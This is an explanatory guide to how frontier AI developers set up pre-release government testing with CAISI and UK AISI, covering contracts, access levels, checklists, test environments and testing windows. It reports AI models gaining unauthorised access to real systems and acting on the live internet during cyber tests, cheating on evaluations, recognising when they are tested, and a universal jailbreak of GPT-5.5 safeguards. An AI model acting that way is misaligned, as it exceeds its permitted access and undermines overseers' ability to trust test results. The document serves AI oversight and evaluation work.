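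CAISI is also studying a technical way to protect both sides' confidential material. NIST's *Announcement* describes a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for secure computation between organisations. In principle, such software could let an evaluator test a model without seeing the model itself or revealing the test questions to the developer. This is still a research project, so a developer with a launch approaching should rely on a contract instead.

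The agreement also has to cover what happens when testing ends. The developer can close accounts the same day, but if it has supplied the model's weights, it will want proof that the evaluator has deleted every copy. The evaluator has good reason to keep the model's answers, because without them nobody can check a disputed result or compare the model fairly with its successor. But those answers may include working attack code or instructions for making a pathogen, which a thief could use without the model. A sensible compromise is to delete weights and passwords at once and keep the answers on a secure system for a fixed period. CAISI may be unable to agree to destroy everything, because US agencies must follow federal record-keeping rules.

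### Classified testing and other agencies

If CAISI proposes classified testing, the developer can decline and accept a shallower test, or agree and decide how much its staff need to learn from the results. Officials can explain a finding in detail to staff with clearances, but those staff may not be allowed to repeat it to the engineers who have to fix the problem. A developer with no cleared staff depends on an unclassified summary. An engineer can't learn much about which answers to block from a statement like "The model can assist with a dangerous step." The agreement should therefore require a summary specific enough to act on, and name the official who decides what to leave out.

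Specialists from other agencies join this work through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes, and they regularly give CAISI feedback. CAISI gains expertise it could not afford to hire, but more people see the developer's information. The May announcement does not list the agencies involved, so a developer should ask for the list and require each participant to accept the same confidentiality terms as CAISI.

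The developer should also ask about the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described. Informal briefings are hard to control by contract because they may leave no document to trace. The agreement can at least require CAISI to record who receives the results, including anyone officials brief orally.

A minister told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI passes insights to government departments to help them protect critical national infrastructure, according to Parallel Parliament. A developer would probably accept this for general findings about a model's hacking ability, but it has a better case for refusing when the information concerns an unreleased product or a weakness it hasn't yet fixed.

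### Sharing between the US and UK institutes

For two years, a developer could reasonably expect the two institutes to work together. In April 2024, they agreed to develop tests jointly, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described a plan to work "interoperably" on testing and standards. NIST (2025) reported in September that CAISI had examined OpenAI and Anthropic systems with UK AISI, and that both companies had then described specific security improvements.

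A White House request weakened that expectation in September 2026. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US testing was complete, according to the Politico report relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and claimed this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, and wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

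The US reportedly reversed its request to withhold models from the UK agency in October, but a developer should still prepare for another such request. One reasonable argument for testing in the US first is that a model that can break into computer networks may expose American systems as soon as more people have it. But the British government, quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, argued that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Testing at one institute after the other also takes longer than testing at both at once, and the second institute may find a serious fault when little time remains to fix it.

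A clause in the CAISI agreement allowing sharing with Britain might not have prevented the problem, because a different office made the request, but it would still be useful for ordinary launches. The developer could approve each transfer, which gives it the most control but adds a delay every time, or it could give permanent consent for named institutes. It could also sign a separate agreement with each institute, as Microsoft did in May 2026. That takes more legal work, but UK AISI then gets access directly from the developer instead of through CAISI.

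Any consent to sharing should distinguish between access to the model and information about it. UK AISI has partnerships with other countries' institutes. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) summarises a May 2026 memorandum between UK AISI and Australia on sharing information about AI capabilities, risks and testing methods. The overview does not suggest that UK AISI would give Australia a developer's confidential results, but a developer that agrees to "sharing with allies" without naming them could find it difficult to object if UK AISI did so.

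### Publication and the developer's reply

UK AISI aims to publish its results where it can. However, in January 2026 an MP mentioned that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 for testing and asked whether UK AISI had also received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. A minister refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders may therefore have to rely on the developer even to learn that a test took place.

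The agreement should give the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to identify confidential details and dangerous instructions in the evaluator's findings. The evaluator then removes those and publishes the rest. This is better than a veto over publication, which developers will be tempted to ask for. A veto protects trade secrets, but it also lets a company publish its good results and withhold the bad ones, which would make any published result less convincing. At a minimum, both sides should be free to confirm which version the evaluator tested, on what dates and for which risks. The agreement also needs to let the developer describe the results in its system card, and let the evaluator correct mistakes before the card is published.

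The last term to negotiate is the developer's obligation to the evaluator after a bad result. The public US wording mentions only "voluntary product improvements", and British ministers describe UK AISI's proposals as recommendations. Developers do act on these findings, however. The March answer to Parliament named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had fixed vulnerabilities before release.

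An agreement could go further and require the developer to fix every serious fault before launch. This would protect the public most, but it would give the evaluator a near-veto over the release, which neither government claims to want from voluntary testing. It might also make companies less willing to submit their most capable models.

A duty to reply is easier to accept. The developer would acknowledge a serious finding within a day or two, then state in writing before launch whether it will fix the fault, limit access to the model or accept the risk, and why. The final decision would remain with the developer. If it chooses to fix the fault, the agreement should require a retest so that the evaluators can check the repair themselves.

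## Choosing the model version, access and information to submit

The schedule attached to the access agreement has to name a model version for each launch. The developer therefore has to choose between an early checkpoint, which leaves more time before launch, and the release candidate, which more closely matches the released model.

Outside testers typically run pre-deployment evaluations on development checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of the model, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators rather than governments, but government testers work to the same release schedule.

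A model can change a lot between checkpoints. A month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint with the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone relying on the earlier tests would have thought the model couldn't complete that attack.

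### Using an early checkpoint and a late one

Developers usually compromise by submitting two versions. The evaluators run capability tests on an early checkpoint with its safeguards reduced, then attack the safeguards of the release candidate. Capability tests need to start early because some are slow and a bad result may require the developer to build stronger protections.

Late tests are the most likely to go wrong. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its red team found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from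 checking the final set. The institute's finding therefore applied to safeguards that OpenAI had already changed. A developer can reduce this risk by giving evaluators a working connection to the final configuration a few days before they need it, even if some settings are still provisional.

If two versions are used, the developer should also give the evaluators a written comparison of them. It should list any further training and its subjects, and any changes to the tools, the safeguards, the amount of text the model can handle at once, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A description such as "minor post-training improvements" is too vague, because a small amount of training on security problems could affect the results of a cyber test more than a large amount on poetry.

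The evaluators can then run one set of tests on both versions with the same settings. Most of these tests should be short, because a few runs of a long attack simulation give noisy results. If a model succeeds half the time, about 90% of sets of ten runs will have between three and seven successes, so a change from four successes to six may be due to chance. On 400 short questions, a model with the same success rate will score between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. A few long tasks are still worth including, because two versions with matching scores on short questions may perform differently in a long attack. Before testing starts, the two sides should agree how large a difference would trigger a retest.

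### Testing with and without safeguards

The AI Security Institute asks developers for the version they intend to deploy and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to fine-tune the model and switch the other safeguards on and off. According to NIST, developers also frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards.

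Evaluators need a reduced-safeguard version because the shipped model may refuse a task such as writing attack code whether or not it can do it. Without the refusals, evaluators can measure the skill directly and see what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak.

Some customers may also get a version with some safeguards off. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and lacks the relevant safeguards. Testing the model with those safeguards off is close to testing Mythos 5 as those partners receive it.

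Evaluators need to test the shipped configuration to learn how hard it would be for an ordinary user to reach the dangerous ability, which tests of a reduced-safeguard version can't show. For example, they need to know whether the classifiers catch a disguised request, and whether account monitoring would notice someone who tried 500 variations of it. If a developer publishes only the shipped version's results, one new jailbreak can make them obsolete. Publishing only the results without safeguards would make the model seem more dangerous than most users could make it.

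"Reduced safeguards" can also mean several things. In the cyber tests Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, its models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Such models can still refuse, and evaluators who believed they had a helpful-only version could record those refusals as a lack of ability. The developer should therefore state whether each safeguard is on or off. A helpful-only version has also been trained differently, so its skills may not exactly match the shipped model's, and the evaluators should compare the two on some harmless tasks.

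### Choosing an access level

Developers and evaluators have no standard vocabulary for how much access a test involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they call AL1 to AL3. The levels build on an existing distinction between kinds of model access:

- With **black-box** access, testers send prompts and read what the model writes.
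- With **grey-box** access, they can also see some of its internal workings and fine-tune it on their own data.
- With **white-box** access, they can see everything, including activations (the values the network computes as it processes a prompt) and gradients (how its output would change if its weights changed slightly).

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Assurance and suggested use |
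|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with reasoning traces, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and classifiers that testers can switch off | System prompt and tools; subjects included in and excluded from training; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance, probably limited to obvious weaknesses; for minor updates and low-risk models |
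| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each word, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL1 plus settings used when the model runs, connections to tools and data, and detailed methods for internal tests | At least 20 business days | More reliable capability estimates and better-aimed attacks on safeguards; for significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the testers define, and direct access to the classifiers | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment; for step changes in capability, or launches that depend on the result |

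Log-probabilities, which become available at AL2, show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Developers have not always met even AL1. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. They believe AL1 matches the code's lowest standard of "appropriate" access, but acknowledge others may interpret the code differently.

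AL2 is probably the right level of access to aim for when a government wants to test a leading model. UK AISI's request for fine-tuning already goes beyond AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes classifier scores, details of how their safeguards work and lists of known vulnerabilities, according to the same paper. Charnock and colleagues think that frontier companies could provide AL2 now without serious security risks. That seems right for large developers, but a smaller company might not have the staff to supervise this access.

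The case for AL3 is less certain. White-box methods have exposed hidden abilities in open models, but as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried them on a closed one. They also carry the greatest risk of theft, because activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators white-box tools through a controlled interface, or invite them to work on site. Hurel and colleagues also warn about stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended, so accounts should expire automatically when testing finishes.

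A developer can choose a different level for each kind of access. If it can spare only ten working days, it should offer log-probabilities before a long account of the training data, which the evaluators won't have time to study. Log-probabilities would give them more precise results from fewer attempts, though they still wouldn't have time to design new tests or repeat many failed ones.

### The submission checklist

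UK AISI designs its tests and drafts its report of the results before it connects to a model, so the evaluators can start work on the first day if the developer has sent everything they need.

| Item | What the developer supplies | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | A unique name for the checkpoint and its exact safeguards, with a promise not to change either without notice | Results from different versions get mixed together |
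| System prompt | The full text planned for launch | Testers can't tell whether a refusal comes from training or from an instruction |
| Tools | The software the model can use, its permissions, and the code that connects them | Testers build their own substitutes, which may work less well |
| Reasoning traces | The unedited text the model writes while working towards an answer | Testers struggle to distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability |
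| Rate limits and compute | Limits on requests and text per minute, and the most computing power the model may spend on a task | Tests wait in a queue or stop before the model has finished |
| Developer's own results | Scores, test methods and the prompts that worked best | Testers repeat the search for good prompts and may miss a faulty set-up |
| Known weaknesses | Jailbreaks already found, and safeguards that are incomplete | Testers spend days rediscovering them |
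| Technical contact | A named engineer and a deputy who work during the evaluators' hours | A small fault can stop testing overnight or over a weekend |

Developers can easily overlook rate limits because they rarely affect ordinary customers. If evaluators plan 120 agent tasks with ten attempts at each, and every attempt uses 2 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the tests will use 2.4 billion tokens. At a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, they would take a little over three days. At 100,000 a minute, they would take almost 17 days, too long for a two-week testing window. The developer should ask the evaluators for their expected volume and raise the limit before testing starts.

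The compute allowance can change the result as well as the schedule. UK AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are given more computing power. If evaluators allow less than paying customers will be able to buy, the model will seem weaker than it is.

An unannounced model update can waste evaluators' time. If the developer replaces the checkpoint during testing and doesn't tell them until days later, they have to work out which model produced each result and repeat some of the tests. Automatic abuse detection can also cause delays. Red-teamers send the kind of requests that get customers banned, so unless the developer exempts their accounts, they may lose access and have to spend testing time getting it restored.

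The developer's results help the evaluators spot faults in their own set-up. If the developer's agent solved 70% of a set of public security problems and the evaluators' agent solves 20%, something is probably wrong with a tool or a setting. The evaluators can discover this in an hour if they have the developer's figure. Otherwise, they may spend a week testing a badly configured model and then report that it is weak. A developer that doesn't want to share its full results could tell the evaluators whether their findings contradict those results, as OpenAI did for METR, a private evaluator.

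The entry for tools depends on what the developer is launching. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) pointed out that any future British testing law would have to specify whether it covered only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A developer has to answer the same question now. If the developer plans to sell an agent that can log in to a customer's systems, evaluators who test it only through a chat window will miss the abilities that matter most.

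The technical contact should be someone who helped test the model, rather than a policy officer who has to forward every question. The AI Security Institute asks for regular technical discussions before and during testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* concluded that these collaborations are most effective when technical teams work closely together.

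UK AISI wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, so that its questions stay private. Without logs, the developer's engineers can't look up a failed request, so the evaluators should send them the time and the error message, but not the prompt.

### Signing off the test environment

Besides approving the evaluators and the model version, a developer needs to know whether the model can reach real systems during testing. Several models had such access in 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the private firm that provided the test environment.

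UK AISI, a government evaluator, had a similar problem for a different reason. In July, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Most of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as was then common in such tests. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. eWeek reported that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents during cyber testing that summer.

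Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It had resumed external ones by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic has not given the exact date they resumed, and Reuters quoted the length of the external pause as "several weeks". The pause could have lasted up to 39 days, longer than the full 30-day window under Executive Order 14409. A developer launching a model in August could have lost all its outside cyber testing for reasons unrelated to that model.

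For these reasons, the test environment needs its own sign-off, separate from the decision to share the model. Someone responsible for security at each organisation should sign it, because the people running the tests are under pressure to start. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which would make a good basis for the document:

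- The environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluators verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the main tests, the evaluators check the environment for weaknesses, including by having the model look for them under close human supervision.
- Every task has a solution within the rules, because agents that face an impossible task are more likely to look outside them.
- The prompt lists permitted targets and actions, and phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be wrong.
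- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

The evaluators run the monitor themselves, so it doesn't have to conflict with UK AISI's wish to keep its questions out of developers' logs.

A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would for real attackers, who use the internet. AISI still allows internet access in some tests, but its staff now have to justify it each time, and the institute is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. By 1 October, it had completed some of its security changes but not all. OpenAI promised in August to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on shared practices. Until they do, each developer will have to negotiate its own practices.

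The sign-off should be complete before the testing window opens, since the checks could otherwise take up its first several days. The two sides should repeat it if they change the network, the tools or the model version, because an environment that contained one checkpoint may not contain a more capable one. They should also agree who can stop a test and which other tests may then continue. For example, a fault in a cyber environment need not interrupt chemistry questions to a model that has no tools.

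## How long external testing takes

The testing window opens once both sides have approved the test environment. In the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, government evaluators who tested a model before release had between three working days and about eight days. The usual standards are much longer, with the EU code treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and the US executive order allowing up to 30 days. Whether a short window is enough depends mostly on what the evaluators want to find out and whether they already have tests for it.

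### The parts of a test

In October 2024, the AI Security Institute gave rough durations for three tiers of testing. The light tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The standard tier adds manual work on prompts and some expert red teaming, and takes one to two weeks. The elevated tier, with full red teaming and sometimes a human uplift study, can take several weeks. Evaluators would move up a tier when results were worrying or surprising.

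The institute called these tiers a work in progress, so the exact durations may have changed, but the proportions are still useful. In the light tier, the computing finishes within days, and people need much of the remaining time to check the results and write them up, which more computing power can't speed up much.

| Part | What sets its length | Effect of more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Accounts, connections, tools, and a trial run to find faults | Almost none |
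| Automated task suites | Number of tasks and attempts; rate limits | Large, because many attempts can run at once |
| Elicitation | Rounds of reading failures and changing prompts or tools | Shortens the runs, but not the thinking between them |
| Long agent tasks | The longest single attempt, and the number of reruns | Allows more attempts at once, but can't split one attempt |
| Expert red teaming | Number of specialists and their free hours | Small, except where software generates the attacks |
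| Human-participant studies | Recruiting, instructing and supervising people | None |
| Analysis | Transcripts to read and scores to check | Moderate, if a model does the first reading |
| Report | Drafting, security review and the developer's corrections | Almost none |

Even automated tests sometimes need to be spread out over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes running 89 command-line tasks 15 times each. The company split the 1,335 attempts into three batches, run at different times so that conditions at one moment would not distort the score.

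The steps of an agent attempt have to run in order, because each depends on the one before. With enough compute, 50 ten-hour attempts can run in parallel and finish in ten hours. But if the evaluators then discover a broken tool, they have to run the attempts again, which takes another ten hours. A larger compute allowance can also make a test longer, because an agent that uses it to solve harder tasks needs more time. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that saves some of this effort by stopping tests once their estimates are precise or stable and continuing those whose results are still uncertain.

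Elicitation is probably the easiest part to cut short, because evaluators can always report the score they already have. But stopping early can lead them to greatly underestimate the model. In one of Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) as with the standard one. Evaluators also need separate tasks for tuning the scaffold and for measuring the result, or they may overestimate the model.

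Expert red teaming depends on people, though software is taking over some of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Finding one flaw can be quick (one red team broke ChatGPT's cyber safeguards in six hours), but gaining any confidence that no serious flaws remain takes far longer.

Human-participant studies rarely fit in the window before a launch, so the AI Security Institute uses them to learn what level of model ability should cause concern, then tracks that ability with quicker automated tests. Evaluators can therefore run the slow studies between launches.

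Analysis is taking longer as models find ways to cheat. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators can't just count successes. Anthropic was still correcting Opus 4.6's scores a month after launch. Better detection software had flagged 11 more answers that the model reached by unintended routes in a web-research test, and after a rerun the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. That difference is trivial, but a similar error might matter in a test with only ten attempts.

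A developer or evaluator short on time may ask a model to help with the analysis. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to debug the software used to test it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own results this way, but did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. Outside evaluators can reduce the risk by using a different model and checking a sample of its work by hand.

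### Documented testing windows

The US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and published their findings that November and December. The next joint assessment of a named model in UK AISI's list of posts is of Kimi K3, in July 2026. The timing details for several tests in between come from the developers' system cards.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but it had longer with three later releases, with about two to three weeks for o3 and o4-mini in April, three weeks for GPT-5 in August and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. SecureBio, a private biosecurity group, had only eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

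These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and spot-checked. It includes only tests with a disclosed duration, so it may not represent the industry. In the table below, the details for UK AISI and Apollo Research (a private evaluator) on Opus 4.6 come directly from Anthropic's card. The last row comes from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A dash means that these sources give no detail.

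| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time for testing | Version | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR (private) | About 1 week | – | Most of the work took place in a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR (private) | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR (private) | 15 days according to OpenAI; 3 weeks according to METR | – | METR noted that it had "only three weeks" |
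| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR (private) | 3 weeks | First checkpoint arrived 4 weeks before launch | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI (government) | Less than 1 week | Early snapshot | Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR (private) | 2 weeks | First checkpoint arrived on 4 November | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI (government) | 8 days | Pre-release snapshot | – |
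| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI (government) | 1 week, including at least 2–3 days of red teaming | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI (government) | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Few sabotage scenarios; no other routes to risk; model may recognise tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI (government) | 1 week | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research (private) | Not stated | Early checkpoints from 24 and 26 January | Too little evidence for a formal assessment |
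| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (private) | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI (government) | None before release | – | – |

None of the government windows in the table reached two weeks. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of the EU code's figure. METR came closest to that figure with GPT-5, which it first received on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch on 7 August. METR would have met the EU code's figure if it had access until launch, but it is unclear whether it did, and its testing took three weeks.

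The US order allows at most 30 calendar days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays. That maximum is roughly the minimum that the EU code considers appropriate.

How long before launch the testing ends also affects how useful the results are. UK AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on Monday 24 November. If UK AISI's eight days of testing were calendar days, they ended on Thursday 20 November, which left Anthropic one working day before launch to fix anything found at the end.

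### Are short windows enough?

Two evaluators tested Opus 4.6 at short notice and came to different views of what they could report. In three working days, UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It found no attempts to sabotage AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for the older models. Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take too long, so it gave no formal assessment.

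UK AISI could work quickly because it already had a suitable test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. UK AISI applied the same methods to four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Apollo would have had to develop a new test during the testing window.

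Still, UK AISI had the same problem as Apollo. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of its interactions with UK AISI, but when asked to pick the evaluation from a pair of conversations, it was right 80% of the time. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. UK AISI also warned that a model might commit sabotage extremely rarely. More compute helps evaluators catch rare behaviour, because they can run thousands more conversations at once, but it doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

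A broader objection to short windows is that evaluators have no time to adapt. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can use existing tests and basic prompting but usually can't design new methods, build a scaffold for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that even Anthropic was releasing models every month or two and giving outside testers only days. He objected to the process rather than the model, and expected that he would have accepted the release of Opus 4.6 if it had been tested properly.

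Any test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, and a shorter test gives a looser bound. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill, and each new prompt or scaffold has a 10% chance of revealing it. Evaluators then have a 41% chance of finding the skill within five independent attempts, and an 88% chance within 20. Stopping early can therefore make a capable model look safe.

This reasoning can fail if the evaluators don't have time to notice that the model cheated or had seen the answers in training, because a short test can then overestimate its capabilities. The reasoning also applies only to what a model can do, not to how often it does it, so UK AISI's finding of no sabotage doesn't provide a useful lower bound.

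Defenders of short windows can reply that evaluators now have existing tests to reuse. UK AISI ran its advanced cyber tasks on ten models between August 2025 and May 2026, according to The Decoder. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 52.4%. With a suite like this, evaluators can learn within days whether a new model is much better than its predecessor, and a longer window might not change the answer.

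But a test suite becomes less useful once models score near the maximum. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the level below, so that level can hardly distinguish it from a better model. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's main cyber tests, and Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress. Reusable suites therefore work better for models similar to the last one than for the big jumps in capability that governments most want to catch. Evaluators need time to write harder tests for models that make such jumps.

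Evaluators can also start on earlier checkpoints and use the final window only to confirm their findings. This worked reasonably well for Opus 4.6. UK AISI tested an early snapshot and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that some snapshots were better at tasks related to biological and other weapons, while others were better at cyber or autonomy tasks. Anthropic therefore uses the highest score from any snapshot. An outside evaluator with a single early snapshot can't do that, and could miss the skill in which the final model is strongest.

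A few days is probably enough to check a minor update against a well-tested predecessor, but not to establish that a much more capable model lacks a dangerous skill. The AI Security Institute's tiers were meant to handle this difference by adding deeper tests when the quick tests in the light tier raised concerns. A one-week window leaves no time for the deeper tests, because the light tier alone can take a week, including checking and reporting the results. If evaluators find something alarming on day five, the developer has to extend the window or launch without the deeper tests.

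### Evaluator capacity

Evaluators may also be unable to use a longer window, because government evaluators divide their staff between several models and other projects. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays constant, so that a longer window means more hours of expert work. But if four specialists spend one week on a model, giving them access for four weeks adds no hours of work unless they are free to come back to it. It would still give them time to think between rounds and to repeat tests that failed.

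Only some of UK AISI's roughly 100 employees test new models. Pay is also a constraint. According to The New York Times, staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. CAISI has a much smaller budget and is less stable. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and had lost a director, Collin Burns, four days into the job.

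Even so, NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. That total includes tests run after release, and it may count a two-day check the same as a month of red teaming, so it is a poor guide to how many thorough evaluations CAISI could run at once.

Demand for testing is likely to grow now that five US developers have agreements with CAISI. If each launched a major model every two months, CAISI would have 30 launches a year to cover. With one-week testing windows, it would have a model to test a little over half the time. With windows of 20 business days, it would have an average of more than two models to test at once, with higher numbers in busy months.

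In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and UK AISI ran cyber tests on both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card also lists CAISI and Irregular as external evaluators. UK AISI published its Mythos findings six days after the announcement. It could therefore handle two major models in quick succession, at least in cyber, where it already had a test suite. It is less clear which slower tests it left out.

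When launches coincide, automated suites are the least likely to be disrupted, because evaluators can buy more compute. Specialists will be in short supply, particularly people with security clearances who understand both biology and language models. The AI Security Institute has said that it focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the current best, so a developer with a weaker model can probably expect lighter testing in a month with many launches.

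The two governments can save time by dividing the subjects between them. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI looked for sabotage, while CAISI assessed biological and cyber risks. Together they can test more in a week than either could alone, but neither checks the other's results. This arrangement works only if the developer gives both institutes access, which Anthropic did not do with Mythos 5.1.

Launches also compete with the evaluators' other work. In July 2026, UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 with CAISI, compared open models with closed ones, and reported on its own attacks on AI companies' internal monitors. The same month, its AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet, and the institute had to investigate. An incident like that can occupy the cyber specialists a developer was expecting to test its model.

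## Building a launch schedule around the testing window

A developer can plan a launch by starting from the public release date and subtracting the time each step takes. This gives the date when it has to freeze the checkpoint, meaning stop changing the model so that everyone tests the same version. Law firms advised similar planning soon after Executive Order 14409. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, recommended allowing for up to 30 days of government access and preparing clearances, internal procedures and intellectual property protection beforehand. Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), advised developers to ask federal agencies early whether the classified threshold covers their model.

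Neither firm could give timings for the other steps because the framework did not exist yet. The White House finished it in August, but officials did not disclose when companies would begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The durations in the example below are therefore illustrative, except for the 30-day window, which is the order's maximum.

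### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to launch a covered frontier model to the public on Thursday 15 April 2027. It allows 5 days for set-up, 30 for the government window, 7 for fixes, 5 for a retest and 14 for the trusted-partner stage. Run one after another, these stages take 61 days, so the developer has to freeze the checkpoint by 13 February.

Several of the steps can overlap:

| Step (illustrative length) | One after another | Overlapping |
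|---|---|---|
| Set-up (5 days) | 13–17 February | 25 February–1 March, before the freeze |
| Government window (30 days) | 18 February–19 March | 2–31 March |
| Fixes (7 days) | 20–26 March | 20–26 March, inside the window |
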